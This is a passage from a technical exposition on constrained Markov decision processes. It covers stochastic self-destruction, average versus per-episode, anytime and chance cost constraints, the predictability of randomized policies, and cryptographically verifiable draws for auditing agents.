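In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) propose such constraints for agents that observe their state imperfectly. In their example, a rover must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocky ground damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and its expected cost may be at most 5.

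If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. Both reports are equally likely, so a rover that always enters tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5. Under the usual constraint this is optimal, and the rover enters the tunnel even when the sensor reports rocks and entering will probably damage its wheels. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Requiring a deterministic policy would not prevent it, since always entering tunnel A is already deterministic.

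Their alternative applies the budget $d$ after every history $h_t$ that can occur under the policy:

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\,V_C(h_t) \le d.$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the expected discounted cost of the actions so far, given what the agent knew when it took them, and $V_C(h_t)$ is the expected cost from now on. After a report of rocks, entering tunnel A would bring the sum to $0 + 8 > 5$, so the rover has to take tunnel B.

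Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies these constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic. Suppose a policy randomizes between two actions after some history. The policy stays within the budget after every history that can follow either action. Averaging over the observations that may follow one action, the policy also stays within the budget if the agent takes that action with certainty. The agent can therefore take whichever action has the higher expected reward, and do the same after every history. This argument fails under the usual constraint, because one of the two actions may satisfy the constraint only when averaged with the other.

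In their tests, the approximate policies for the new problem earned rewards competitive with those under the usual constraint and avoided the self-destructive behaviour. But the reward can fall sharply in other problems. If the agent observes the state fully and no cost is negative, $W(h_t)$ is the actual cost so far, so the constraint requires every run to stay within the budget. In the three-start example, each risky action costs at least 2, which exceeds the budget of 1.5, so the agent can never take a risk and earns nothing. If the budget limited only the average cost, the agent could earn 3 with the best deterministic policy and 4 by flipping a coin.

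## Keeping a budget on average and breaking it in single episodes

An agent with an average cost budget of 1.5 can take actions that cost 3 in some episodes because others cost less. How often an episode exceeds the budget, and by how much, depends on the environment and on how the agent randomizes.

### Ten steps and a budget of 5

Suppose an episode has ten steps. At each step the agent chooses between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action with neither. Rewards and costs are undiscounted, and the environment is deterministic. The expected total cost may be at most 5. Since reward and cost are equal, every policy that uses the whole budget earns 5 in expectation and is optimal. Three such policies produce very different episodes.

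| Policy | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin at every step | 37.7% | 1.6 |
| One fair coin at the start, then all risky or all safe | 50% | 5 |
| Risky and safe steps in turn | 0% | none |

The first figure follows from counting. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten coin tosses, 252 contain exactly five risky steps. Half of the other 772 contain more than five, so 386 sequences exceed the budget.

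Alternating is the best choice for an operator who cares about single episodes, and here it gives up no reward. With a budget of 5.5, however, staying within the budget in every episode does reduce reward. Each episode's cost is a whole number, so a policy whose cost averages 5.5 must exceed the budget in some episodes. A policy that never exceeds it earns at most 5.

| Policy with an average cost of 5.5 | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
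|---|---|---|
| Five risky steps, then a sixth with probability 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Risky with probability 0.55 at every step | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| One draw at the start, all risky with probability 0.55 | 55% | 4.5 |
| Five risky steps, then five more with probability 0.1 | 10% | 4.5 |

The first policy needs a single coin toss and limits the excess to 0.5. It resembles the policies that *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* constructs for discounted problems.

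The last policy also makes a single draw but exceeds the budget much less often. No policy with the same average cost can exceed the budget less than 10% of the time. If a policy exceeds it with probability $v$, its average cost is at most $5(1-v) + 10v = 5 + 5v$, so an average of 5.5 requires $v$ to be at least 0.1. The constraint on expected cost doesn't determine whether frequent small violations are worse than rare large ones, so an operator has to decide.

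### Chance in the policy and chance in the environment

In the ten-step example, all the variation in cost comes from the agent's random choices, so an agent that stops randomizing has the same cost in every episode. In most environments, the environment itself also adds variation.

In the three-start example, the best deterministic policy takes the risk only in $s_1$. Its expected cost is 1, within the budget of 1.5, but a third of episodes start in $s_1$ and cost 3, twice the budget. The optimal randomized policy also takes the risk in $s_2$ half the time, so it exceeds the budget in $\tfrac13 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$ of episodes. The variance of its cost is 2.25, of which 1.5 comes from differences between the start states and 0.75 from the random choice in $s_2$.

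Making a policy deterministic doesn't necessarily reduce violations. The agent that takes the risk in $s_2$ only when the starting second is even is deterministic, but it still exceeds the budget in half of all episodes, as often as the agent that tosses a coin. Alternating helps in the ten-step example because it makes the risky steps of an episode depend on each other, so that there are always five, and not because it is deterministic.

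### What an average guarantees

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits how often very expensive episodes can occur. For an expected cost of at most $d$ and any $k > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{cost} \ge k d) \le \frac1k.$$

At most half of all episodes can cost twice the budget or more, and at most a tenth can cost ten times the budget. If more did, those episodes alone would push the average above $d$.

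This is the only guarantee that holds in general. The single coin flip at the start of the ten-step example reaches the limit for $k = 2$, since half of its episodes cost 10. For $k = 1$ the bound on the probability is 1, so the inequality doesn't limit how often an episode exceeds the budget by a little. If an episode costs 5.05 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, the average is just under 5, but 99% of episodes exceed 5. If the budget is zero, an episode with a positive cost has probability zero. If costs can be negative, the inequality fails, because credits in some episodes can offset any cost in others.

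An operator could use the inequality to choose a lower budget. Keeping the expected cost at 0.25 ensures that at most 5% of episodes cost more than 5. But in the ten-step example, this lower budget reduces the reward to 0.25, although an agent can earn 5 without ever exceeding the original budget. McMahan and Zhu (2024) show in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that lowering the budget on expected cost until every run is safe can lead to policies that are arbitrarily far from optimal.

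Papers on learning sometimes guarantee safety "with high probability", but that probability may not refer to single episodes. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it refers to the learning process. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent tries has an *expected* cost within the budget. The paper states that a single run may still exceed the budget.

### Episode costs of trained agents

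In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how trained agents' costs vary between episodes. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In the navigation tasks, the robot incurs costs for safety violations such as entering hazards. In the locomotion tasks, each step above a speed limit costs 1.

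After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and recorded the average cost of all episodes and of the ten with the highest costs. They call the second average CVaR, here in its usual sense of an average over the worst cases. During these runs the agent always took the mean action of its learned distribution, so the policy was deterministic and all the variation came from the environment, which in navigation had a new layout in each episode.

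The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three training runs. The Lagrangian methods adjust a multiplier during training, and CPO limits the expected cost at each policy update. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, penalizes predicted high costs.

| Task | Method | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
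| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Ant (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

In PointPush1, OQ-SAC's average cost was within the budget, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes was about eight times the budget. The ratio of these two averages (the last two columns) is about 10, the maximum possible when costs are nonnegative, so practically all of the cost came from one episode in ten.

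The navigation policies that kept to the budget on average earned little or no reward. Those that earned high rewards, such as TRPO-Lagrangian in PointGoal1, exceeded the budget even on average. The experiment therefore has only a few examples of policies that are safe on average but not in their worst episodes, and none of them performs its task well.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraints in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. One raised the multiplier in response to the recent episodes with the highest costs, and another showed the agent how much of its budget remained. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In locomotion, several methods brought the worst episodes within the budget and kept a high reward.

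Their explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in every evaluated episode, with a median reward of 2,931. In PointButton1, another navigation task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in reward.

The number of hazards may matter too. In PointGoal1, as the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the reward stayed near 27 while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, the reward fell to 6.8 and the cost rose to 397. But each setting had only one training run, and the result for two hazards did not fit the pattern. Some other difference between locomotion and navigation tasks could also be responsible, since at least one method controlled the worst episodes in each locomotion task and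 none did in any navigation task.

### A budget that holds in every run

An almost-sure constraint requires the agent to keep the budget in every run that has positive probability. McMahan and Zhu study a version that they call an anytime constraint, under which the agent must also keep the budget at every point during the run:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Big] = 1,$$

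where $H$ is the number of steps and $B$ is the budget. If no cost is negative, checking the total at the end is enough. The difference matters for resources that the agent can replenish. Suppose a car has 10 units of fuel, burns 12 and then buys 5. Its total consumption is only 7, but it runs out of fuel before it reaches the filling station.

Randomizing doesn't help an agent under this constraint, for the same reason as under the constraints of Ho and colleagues. The agent must stay within the budget whichever way a coin lands, so it can always take the action with the higher expected reward. In the ten-step example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step but stops taking risks after the fifth earns 4.4 on average, while one that takes the first five risks earns 5.

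But the agent needs to know how much it has already spent. Suppose there are two steps and a budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take an action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. An agent that doesn't remember the first cost earns nothing, because it can never take this action without risking a total cost of 2. An agent that remembers can take the action whenever the first cost was 0, which is half the time, so it earns 5 on average. We can make this difference as large as we like by raising the reward.

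McMahan and Zhu therefore add the accumulated cost to the state. Starting from the initial state and a cost of zero, they allow only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget. Each possible outcome of an allowed action gives a new pair of state and accumulated cost. If no action is allowed at a pair, the method gives that pair a value of minus infinity, so an optimal agent avoids every action that might lead there. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP without a budget, so it has an optimal deterministic policy, which the agent can find by working backwards. In the ten-step example, the agent takes the risk whenever its total is below 5.

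The computation grows in proportion to the number of different totals possible at a given step. In the ten-step example there are at most six. If the risky actions cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, there can be 1,024. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no chance events, because it includes the knapsack problem with indivisible goods. Allowing randomization makes the problem easier when the budget is on expected cost, but not here. In one of their tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while an approximation that can exceed the budget slightly took about two seconds for 100 steps.

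When the budget must hold in every run, small changes can also sharply reduce the optimal reward. If we lower the budget in the ten-step example from 5 to 4.99, an agent that must keep it in every run can take only four risks, so it loses a whole unit of reward. An agent with the same budget on expected cost loses only 0.01. The first agent can also lose a whole unit if a risky step turns out to cost 1.01 instead of 1.

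Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same idea for discounted costs. Their agent sees a remaining budget $z$ that starts at $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The remaining budget is divided by $\gamma$ because costs at the next step count for less. With a budget of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that costs 1 leaves $(10-1)/0.9 = 10$, so the agent can take such an action at every step indefinitely.

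An infinite penalty for a negative $z$ would enforce the budget in every run. Learning algorithms can't work with infinite values, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty. They prove that the Bellman equation holds for the enlarged problem and that, as the penalty grows, the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem. The method changes only the environment that the agent observes, so it works with existing learning algorithms, and a single policy can learn to handle different budgets. Tetteh and Fleming tested this method as one of their four kinds of stricter constraints, and it failed in the same way as the others, so showing the agent its remaining budget evidently doesn't guarantee that it learns to stay within that budget.

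### Allowing a small probability of violation

Many environments leave the agent no way to stay within the budget in every run. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big] \le \delta.$$

Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that this probability depends on the whole run and that the set of feasible policies is generally not convex. For instance, in the ten-step example, taking the risk only in the first five steps never exceeds the budget of 5, and neither does taking it only in the last five. But averaging the two policies' action probabilities at each step gives the fair coin at every step, which exceeds the budget in 37.7% of episodes.

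We can also handle a chance constraint by adding the accumulated cost to the state and introducing an extra cost of 1 that the agent incurs when its total first exceeds $d$. The expected extra cost is the probability of a violation, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary budget of $\delta$ on an expected cost, and the agent may again need to randomize. If the numbers of steps and possible totals are finite, the theorem on randomizations applies to the enlarged problem, and one randomization per active chance constraint is enough. For $\delta = 0$, the agent does not need to randomize because it has a budget of zero on a cost that is never negative, as with the almost-sure constraint.

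Suppose the agent in the ten-step example may exceed its budget of 5 with a probability of at most 0.1. A deterministic policy takes the same number of risks in every episode, so it exceeds the budget either always or never, and the best one that meets the constraint earns 5. An agent that takes five risks and then, with probability 0.1, takes the other five as well earns 5.5 on average. It takes all five because the constraint limits only how often the agent exceeds the budget, not by how much.

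A limit on the average cost of the worst episodes, the quantity that Tetteh and Fleming measured, does account for the size of violations. The following table compares the constraints in the three-start example, each with a cost limit of 1.5.

| Constraint | Optimal policy | Optimal reward | Best deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1.5 | Risk always in $s_1$, half the time in $s_2$ | 4 | 3 |
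| Cost above 1.5 in at most 10% of episodes | Risk in $s_1$ with probability 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Worst 10% of episodes cost at most 1.5 on average | Risk in $s_1$ with probability 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cost at most 1.5 in every episode | Never take the risk | 0 | 0 |

Lu and Yi study how many samples an agent needs to learn under a chance constraint when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Their method tracks the remaining budget $b$ and computes the probability $q$ of a violation backwards from the end. For a deterministic policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with budget $b$ left,

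$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\; q(s',b',h+1),$$

where $b'$ is the budget left after paying for $a$. At the end, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The method rounds costs up and the initial budget down, and uses the least favourable transition probabilities that are compatible with the samples. With high probability the computed $q$ is then at least as large as the true one, for all policies under consideration at once, so the agent doesn't have to test each policy separately.

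For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the required number of samples grows roughly as

$$SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $\rho$ is a safety margin in the violation probability. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can need substantially fewer in the worst case. Their result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a solver can find the best policy for the estimated model, which may be hard.

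The guarantee also holds only relative to deterministic policies whose violation probability is at most $\delta - \rho$. In the three-start example with $\delta = 0.1$, every feasible deterministic policy earns nothing, while a randomized policy earns 0.9. Lu and Yi offer a second algorithm for randomized policies, but they guarantee only that the policy it finds approximately satisfies conditions that an optimum must meet.

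### Haviv's objection to constraints on averages

In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv used a small example to argue that constraints on averages can lead to unreasonable decisions. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce the example and reply to it. (*Operations Research Letters*, which had published Haviv's paper, published their reply in 2012.)

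The process starts in state $x$. With probability 1/2 it enters chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves, and otherwise it moves to state $y$. There the agent chooses action $a$, which leads to chain 2, or action $b$, which leads to chain 3. Some states in each chain are bad, and the expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

| Chain | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
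|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance | \$0 | 20% |
| 2 | Action $a$ in $y$ | \$10 | at most 5% |
| 3 | Action $b$ in $y$ | \$20 | 10% |

Action $b$ would bring the expected share to $\tfrac12(20\% + 10\%) = 15\%$, which is too high, so the agent has to choose $a$. But if the process started in $y$, the agent would choose $b$, because 10% is within the limit and the reward is twice as high. The optimal policy from $x$ therefore violates Bellman's principle of optimality, because it is not optimal from $y$, a state the process can reach from $x$.

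Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal in $y$ if we adjust the limit. Let $f$ be the share of time in bad states after $y$. The original constraint requires

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 20\% + \tfrac12 f \le 12.5\%,$$

so $f$ can be at most 5%, and only $a$ satisfies this. They prove that a policy that is optimal from the start, with suitable multipliers, is also optimal at every state it can reach, provided that the limit there takes the other branches into account. The multipliers stay the same, but the remaining budget changes.

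They suspect this would not satisfy Haviv. An agent in $y$ knows it will never enter chain 1, yet it can't choose $b$ because of the bad states in chain 1.

A second example shows the opposite effect. A person plays a lottery, and the expected share of time spent broke may be at most 30%. Those who lose can keep their share at 20% by not buying a yacht. Those who win can save the money or squander it. If the probability of winning is 1%, the losers leave an average slack of $0.99 \cdot 10\% = 9.9$ percentage points, and a winner who is always broke uses only $0.01 \cdot 70\% = 0.7$ points of it. The constraint therefore allows the winner to squander everything, which is optimal in this example. It allows this because winning is so unlikely that the average hardly changes, not because the winner has more money.

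The dependence on other branches also causes problems when agents replan. In a simplified version of the cave example, Ho and colleagues compare a policy that chooses tunnel A throughout, with an expected reward of 12, and one that chooses tunnel B from the start, with a reward of 10. Both have an expected cost of 5, so the first is optimal. But if the rover replans after a report of rocks, with 5 as the limit on its remaining expected cost, it switches to tunnel B and earns less on average than the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the start.

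Haviv instead proposes sample-path constraints, which require the long-run share of time in bad states to stay within the limit with probability one, not just on average over runs. A policy that satisfies such a constraint from the start also satisfies it from every state it can reach, so the lottery winner can no longer squander the money. But in Haviv's example no policy satisfies the constraint, because half of all runs enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states. According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv noticed this but offered no solution.

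A policy can randomize and still satisfy a sample-path constraint on a long-run average. Suppose again that a machine runs fast at a cost of 1 per step or slowly at no cost, with a budget of 0.4 per step. If the agent runs it fast with probability 0.4 at each step, the long-run average cost is 0.4 with probability one. If the agent instead draws once at the start and runs the machine always fast with probability 0.4 and always slowly otherwise, 40% of runs have an average cost of 1. The sample-path constraint therefore allows randomizing at each step but not this initial draw, whereas a limit on the expected average allows both.

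*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (Ross and Varadarajan, 1989) shows that the two kinds of constraint are equivalent in some classes of problems but lead to different policies in many others. There may be no stationary policy that is even nearly optimal under a limit on the expected average, but there always is one under a sample-path constraint if the agent can get from any state to any other and some policy satisfies the constraint. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* extends this result to processes that can get stuck in separate groups of states, like those in Haviv's example.

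Finally, Chong and colleagues suggest applying constraints only to what the agent's decisions affect. In Haviv's example, the 12.5% limit would apply separately to chains 2 and 3 but not to chain 1, which the agent in $y$ can't influence. Action $b$ is then feasible and optimal whether the process starts in $x$ or $y$. This is reasonable if the limit is a standard for judging decisions, but it defeats the purpose of a cap on total harm, because the expected share of time in bad states rises to 15%.

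The problem also arises outside artificial examples. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers agents that must reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe region low. A run can end in either the target or the unsafe region, so the process has separate groups of states, as in Haviv's example, and Bellman's principle may fail. The paper treats the choice of policy and multiplier as a two-player game and derives a learning algorithm from it. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead tracks how much risk the agent may still take, and uses Haviv's example to check that the agent has no reason to depart from its plan later.

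## Predicting and auditing a policy that randomizes

People may be unable to predict an agent's next action, or to show afterwards that it acted as designed, even when its policy stays within budget. The theorem on the number of randomizations helps with both problems, because some optimal policy randomizes in no more states than there are budgets. In every other state, an observer who knows the policy and sees the state can predict the action with certainty.

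### Where the uncertain actions occur

The theorem does not limit how often the agent visits those few states. In the three-start example, a third of all episodes start in $s_2$, the only state in which the agent randomizes.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much the random choice can matter. At the right multiplier, the risky and safe actions in $s_2$ have the same value to the agent, so it can choose between them at random. But if the cost is a risk of injury, the person who bears it cares a great deal about which action the agent takes.

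An operator may also deploy a policy that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, a policy trained with an entropy bonus randomizes in many more states.

### Measuring unpredictability

To account for the frequency of visits, we can weight the entropy of the action choice in each state by the expected discounted number of visits $m(s)$:

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_s m(s)\,h(s), \qquad h(s) = -\sum_a \sigma(a|s)\log_2 \sigma(a|s).$$

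With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. $U$ is the total uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the policy and sees each state before the agent acts.

The following table applies the measure to the three-start example. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the observer's best guess is wrong.

| Policy | Budget | Bits per episode | Wrong guesses |
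|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy | 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Optimal policy | 1.5 | 0.33 | 17% |
| Optimal policy | 1.8 | 0.24 | 7% |
| Policy with an entropy bonus, $\tau = 1$ | 1.5 | 0.60 | 21% |

With a budget of 1.5, the best deterministic policy removes a third of a bit of uncertainty and gives up one unit of reward, or 3 units per bit.

When a policy depends on the past, an observer can also use the past to predict its actions. For the machine with a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 50, flipping a fair coin at every step leaves the observer with 100 bits of uncertainty per run. Flipping a fair coin once before the start leaves 1 bit, because the first action reveals the rest. Running fast for 68 steps and then randomizing once leaves only 0.1 bits, because one outcome is much more likely than the other and half of all runs end before the draw.

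A policy's actions can be easy to predict even when its discounted cost is not. If the policy flips a single coin at the start, its actions are easy to predict after one step, but its discounted cost varies far more between runs than if it flipped a coin at every step.

### Training agents to be predictable

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train agents whose movements are easy to predict. It measures predictability by the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state given the earlier states. This can differ greatly from the uncertainty about actions. The machine never changes its state, so its entropy rate is zero even if a coin decides its speed at every step. A car on ice may follow a deterministic policy and still slide unpredictably.

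Their agents maximize reward minus a constant $k$ times the entropy rate. The entropy rate depends on the agent's own randomness, so it can't serve directly as a cost for each state and action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with the entropy of the next state once the action is known:

$$e(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\log p(s'|s,a).$$

The long-run average of $e$ never exceeds the true entropy rate, and the two are equal for deterministic policies. Minimizing the average of $e$ is an ordinary MDP problem, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. That policy also minimizes the true entropy rate, so an agent whose only objective is predictability never needs to randomize.

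In a simulated highway task, a standard learning algorithm reached an average speed of 5.6 and a total reward of 18.9 per episode. With $k=1$, the agents slowed to 5.1 and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step, but their episodes lasted longer, so the total reward rose to 20.9. Predictable driving is not always cautious, however, since predictability-trained agents in a roundabout kept a constant high speed to get through the complicated part quickly.

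The method would not remove randomization that a budget requires. The quantity $e$ ignores the agent's own randomness, and it is zero for every policy in a deterministic environment. Where it is not zero, it only changes the reward for each state-action pair. If the reward, the cost and $e$ are all long-run averages, the constrained problem is still linear, and its optimum may still randomize.

We could instead penalize the entropy of the actions. In the three-start example, a penalty above 3 per bit makes the best deterministic policy optimal, because the penalty then exceeds what the agent gains by randomizing.

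### Objections to randomized decisions

In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan argues that artificial decision-makers must be predictable and trustworthy, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. He considers deterministic policies inherently predictable, and adds that they are easy to implement and help several agents coordinate.

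A deterministic policy is predictable to an observer who knows the policy and sees everything it depends on. The drivers around a self-driving car usually don't know its policy or see all of its inputs. If the car changes lanes whenever a hidden sensor reading exceeds a threshold, its lane changes look random to them.

A second objection is that randomization treats identical cases differently. Two people in $s_2$ have the same chance of the risky action, but one may receive it and the other not. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state avoids this, but giving everyone in $s_2$ the risky action exceeds the budget, so the policy must give it to nobody there. If the action is a scarce treatment that people want, many of them would probably prefer some chance of receiving it to none.

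*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that a random draw can be a fair way to choose among equally deserving applicants when there are too few places, as in the US Diversity Visa Lottery, provided that the operator can neither control nor predict the result. Choosing by an irrelevant detail of the state, such as the second at which an episode starts, treats people no more equally than a random draw. It may be worse if the detail is related to where they live or who they are.

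The third objection concerns reproducibility. Software can address this by computing all its random choices from one recorded number, called a seed. For example, it can turn the seed and a case number into a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and take the risk in $s_2$ if $u < 1/2$. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the calculation and get the same action. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári accepts that such pseudorandom numbers reduce the problem, but thinks that accountability and explainability remain unresolved.

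He is right about explanation, at least for individual outcomes. If $u$ was 0.37, the seed explains why the software chose the risky action, but that number has nothing to do with the person's case. The operator can explain the probability by showing that the budget allows the risky action in only half of the cases in $s_2$, but there is no further reason for choosing this case over another.

Deterministic policies can also be awkward to explain. With a budget of 1.8, the best deterministic policy takes the risk in $s_3$ but not in $s_2$, although $s_2$ offers twice as much reward per unit of cost. The operator would have to tell people in $s_2$ that their case was the better one but did not fit in the remaining budget.

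Accountability is harder because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, any outcome the coin could have produced is consistent with the rules. Even if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a single tails doesn't prove that something went wrong. A corrupt official could therefore choose the outcome and claim that the coin produced it.

### Draws that anyone can check

The official could also repeat the toss until it gives the result they want. Suppose an operator prefers the risky action in $s_2$ and secretly redraws once whenever the first draw selects the safe action. The agent then takes the risky action there with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, and the expected cost rises from 1.5 to 1.75. With up to five draws, the probability is 97% and the expected cost is 1.97.

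Publishing the code and the seed doesn't prevent this, because the operator can use a computer to try thousands or millions of seeds in minutes and publish the most convenient one. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) describes the same trick with an urn, where a dishonest agent records two draws and releases only one. It calls for draws that nobody can predict or influence, a public mechanism, and a record of everything that happened.

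Cryptography can meet these demands. Before the cases are known, the operator publishes a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which fixes the policy and a secret number without revealing them. Later, a public source of random numbers, called a beacon, issues a value that the operator can't control. The seed combines the secret number, the beacon's value and an identifier for the case. Without the identifier, the operator could reorder the cases so that favoured ones receive convenient numbers.

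The policy can even stay secret. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of airport searches where software always selects people on a search list and selects everyone else with a probability of 5%. Cryptographic methods let travellers check that their selection was correct without learning whether they are on the list.

Other designs spread trust among more people. In *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026), every participant contributes a share of the randomness, and any observer can confirm the result from a public record. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) uses commitments for legal procedures, where many countries randomize to avoid biased decisions or the appearance of bias.

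*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates how much secret redrawing can distort an audit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items in a private dataset are flawed and the owner discloses a random 10% of the items. One honest draw misses every flawed item with probability 0.35. If the owner secretly makes five draws and discloses the one with the fewest flawed items, that probability rises to 0.88.

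In their protocol, the owner registers a commitment to all the items with several independent servers. The beacon issues a value every three seconds, and the value two rounds after the commitment determines the sample. Servers accept only one commitment under each agreed name. An owner might still abandon a bad draw and blame it on an unresponsive server. The auditors therefore query the servers for what the owner registered and count an abandoned draw as a failed audit. The draw is sound as long as the beacon is secure and at least one of the required servers is honest.

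The protocol proves that the sample was drawn at random from the registered items, but not that the owner registered every item. Verifiable draws for an agent have the same gap, because they cover only the cases in the log.

The software that carries out such a protocol also needs checking. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) uses formal methods to analyse a simplified version of Kroll's protocol, but leaves out the part that produces verifiable random numbers. Its method could not handle adversaries whose behaviour depends on the randomness.

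If the draws are verifiable, an auditor can check every action in the log separately. In $s_2$, the auditor recomputes $u$ and confirms that the agent took the risk exactly when $u$ was below 1/2.

### How many visits an audit needs

Without verifiable draws, the auditor has to estimate the probability from how often the agent takes each action. A single visit to $s_2$ says almost nothing, because either action is compatible with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. For $n$ independent draws with true probability $q$ and observed share $\hat q$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

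$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat q - q| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To estimate $q$ within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\cdot 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

visits. The bound is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385 visits if $q$ is near 1/2. An error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445 visits by Hoeffding's inequality.

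These are visits to the randomized state, not episodes. Since a third of episodes start in $s_2$, the auditor needs about 2,200 episodes. If the state occurred in one episode in a thousand, the auditor would need about 738,000 episodes.

Auditing is easier because the policy randomizes in only one state. In $s_1$ and $s_3$, the agent should act deterministically, so one wrong action proves a fault. The auditor needs statistics only in $s_2$.

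An operator could take the risk in half of all cases without randomizing, for example by always taking it for people from one district and never for people from another. To detect this, the auditor would have to estimate the share within each group, with 738 visits for each, and could still miss some other pattern. A verifiable draw rules out all such patterns for the cases in the log.

### One draw for a whole deployment

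More data doesn't help if the agent randomizes only once. In the three-start example, the optimal mixture gives equal weight to two deterministic policies, with average costs of 2 and 1. Drawing one of them before each episode has the same effect as tossing a coin in $s_2$.

Suppose instead that the operator draws once, when the system goes into service. With probability 1/2, the draw selects the policy that costs 2. The average cost in any sufficiently long log of this deployment will then exceed the budget of 1.5, even though the design meets the budget on average over the draw. After 1,000 episodes, the average cost will be close to 2, with a standard error of about 0.045, so the auditor can't attribute the excess to chance variation between episodes. If the draw selects the other policy, the average cost will be close to 1, and the auditor can't tell from the log that the design was equally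 likely to exceed the budget.

Either log gives an auditor only one draw from which to estimate the weight of 1/2. To estimate it within 0.05, the auditor would need logs from 738 separate deployments. A verifiable draw would prove that the operator followed the design, but it would not reduce the cost of this deployment.

Whether the operator has broken the rules depends on what the budget averages over. If a company runs 100 independent systems under one shared budget, their average expected cost has a standard deviation of only 0.05 around 1.5, so a single draw for each system may be acceptable. If each system must meet the budget over its own lifetime, the operator should draw again for every episode. One advantage of the single draw is that everyone in $s_2$ receives the same treatment for as long as the system is in use.

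### Correct draws with the wrong probability

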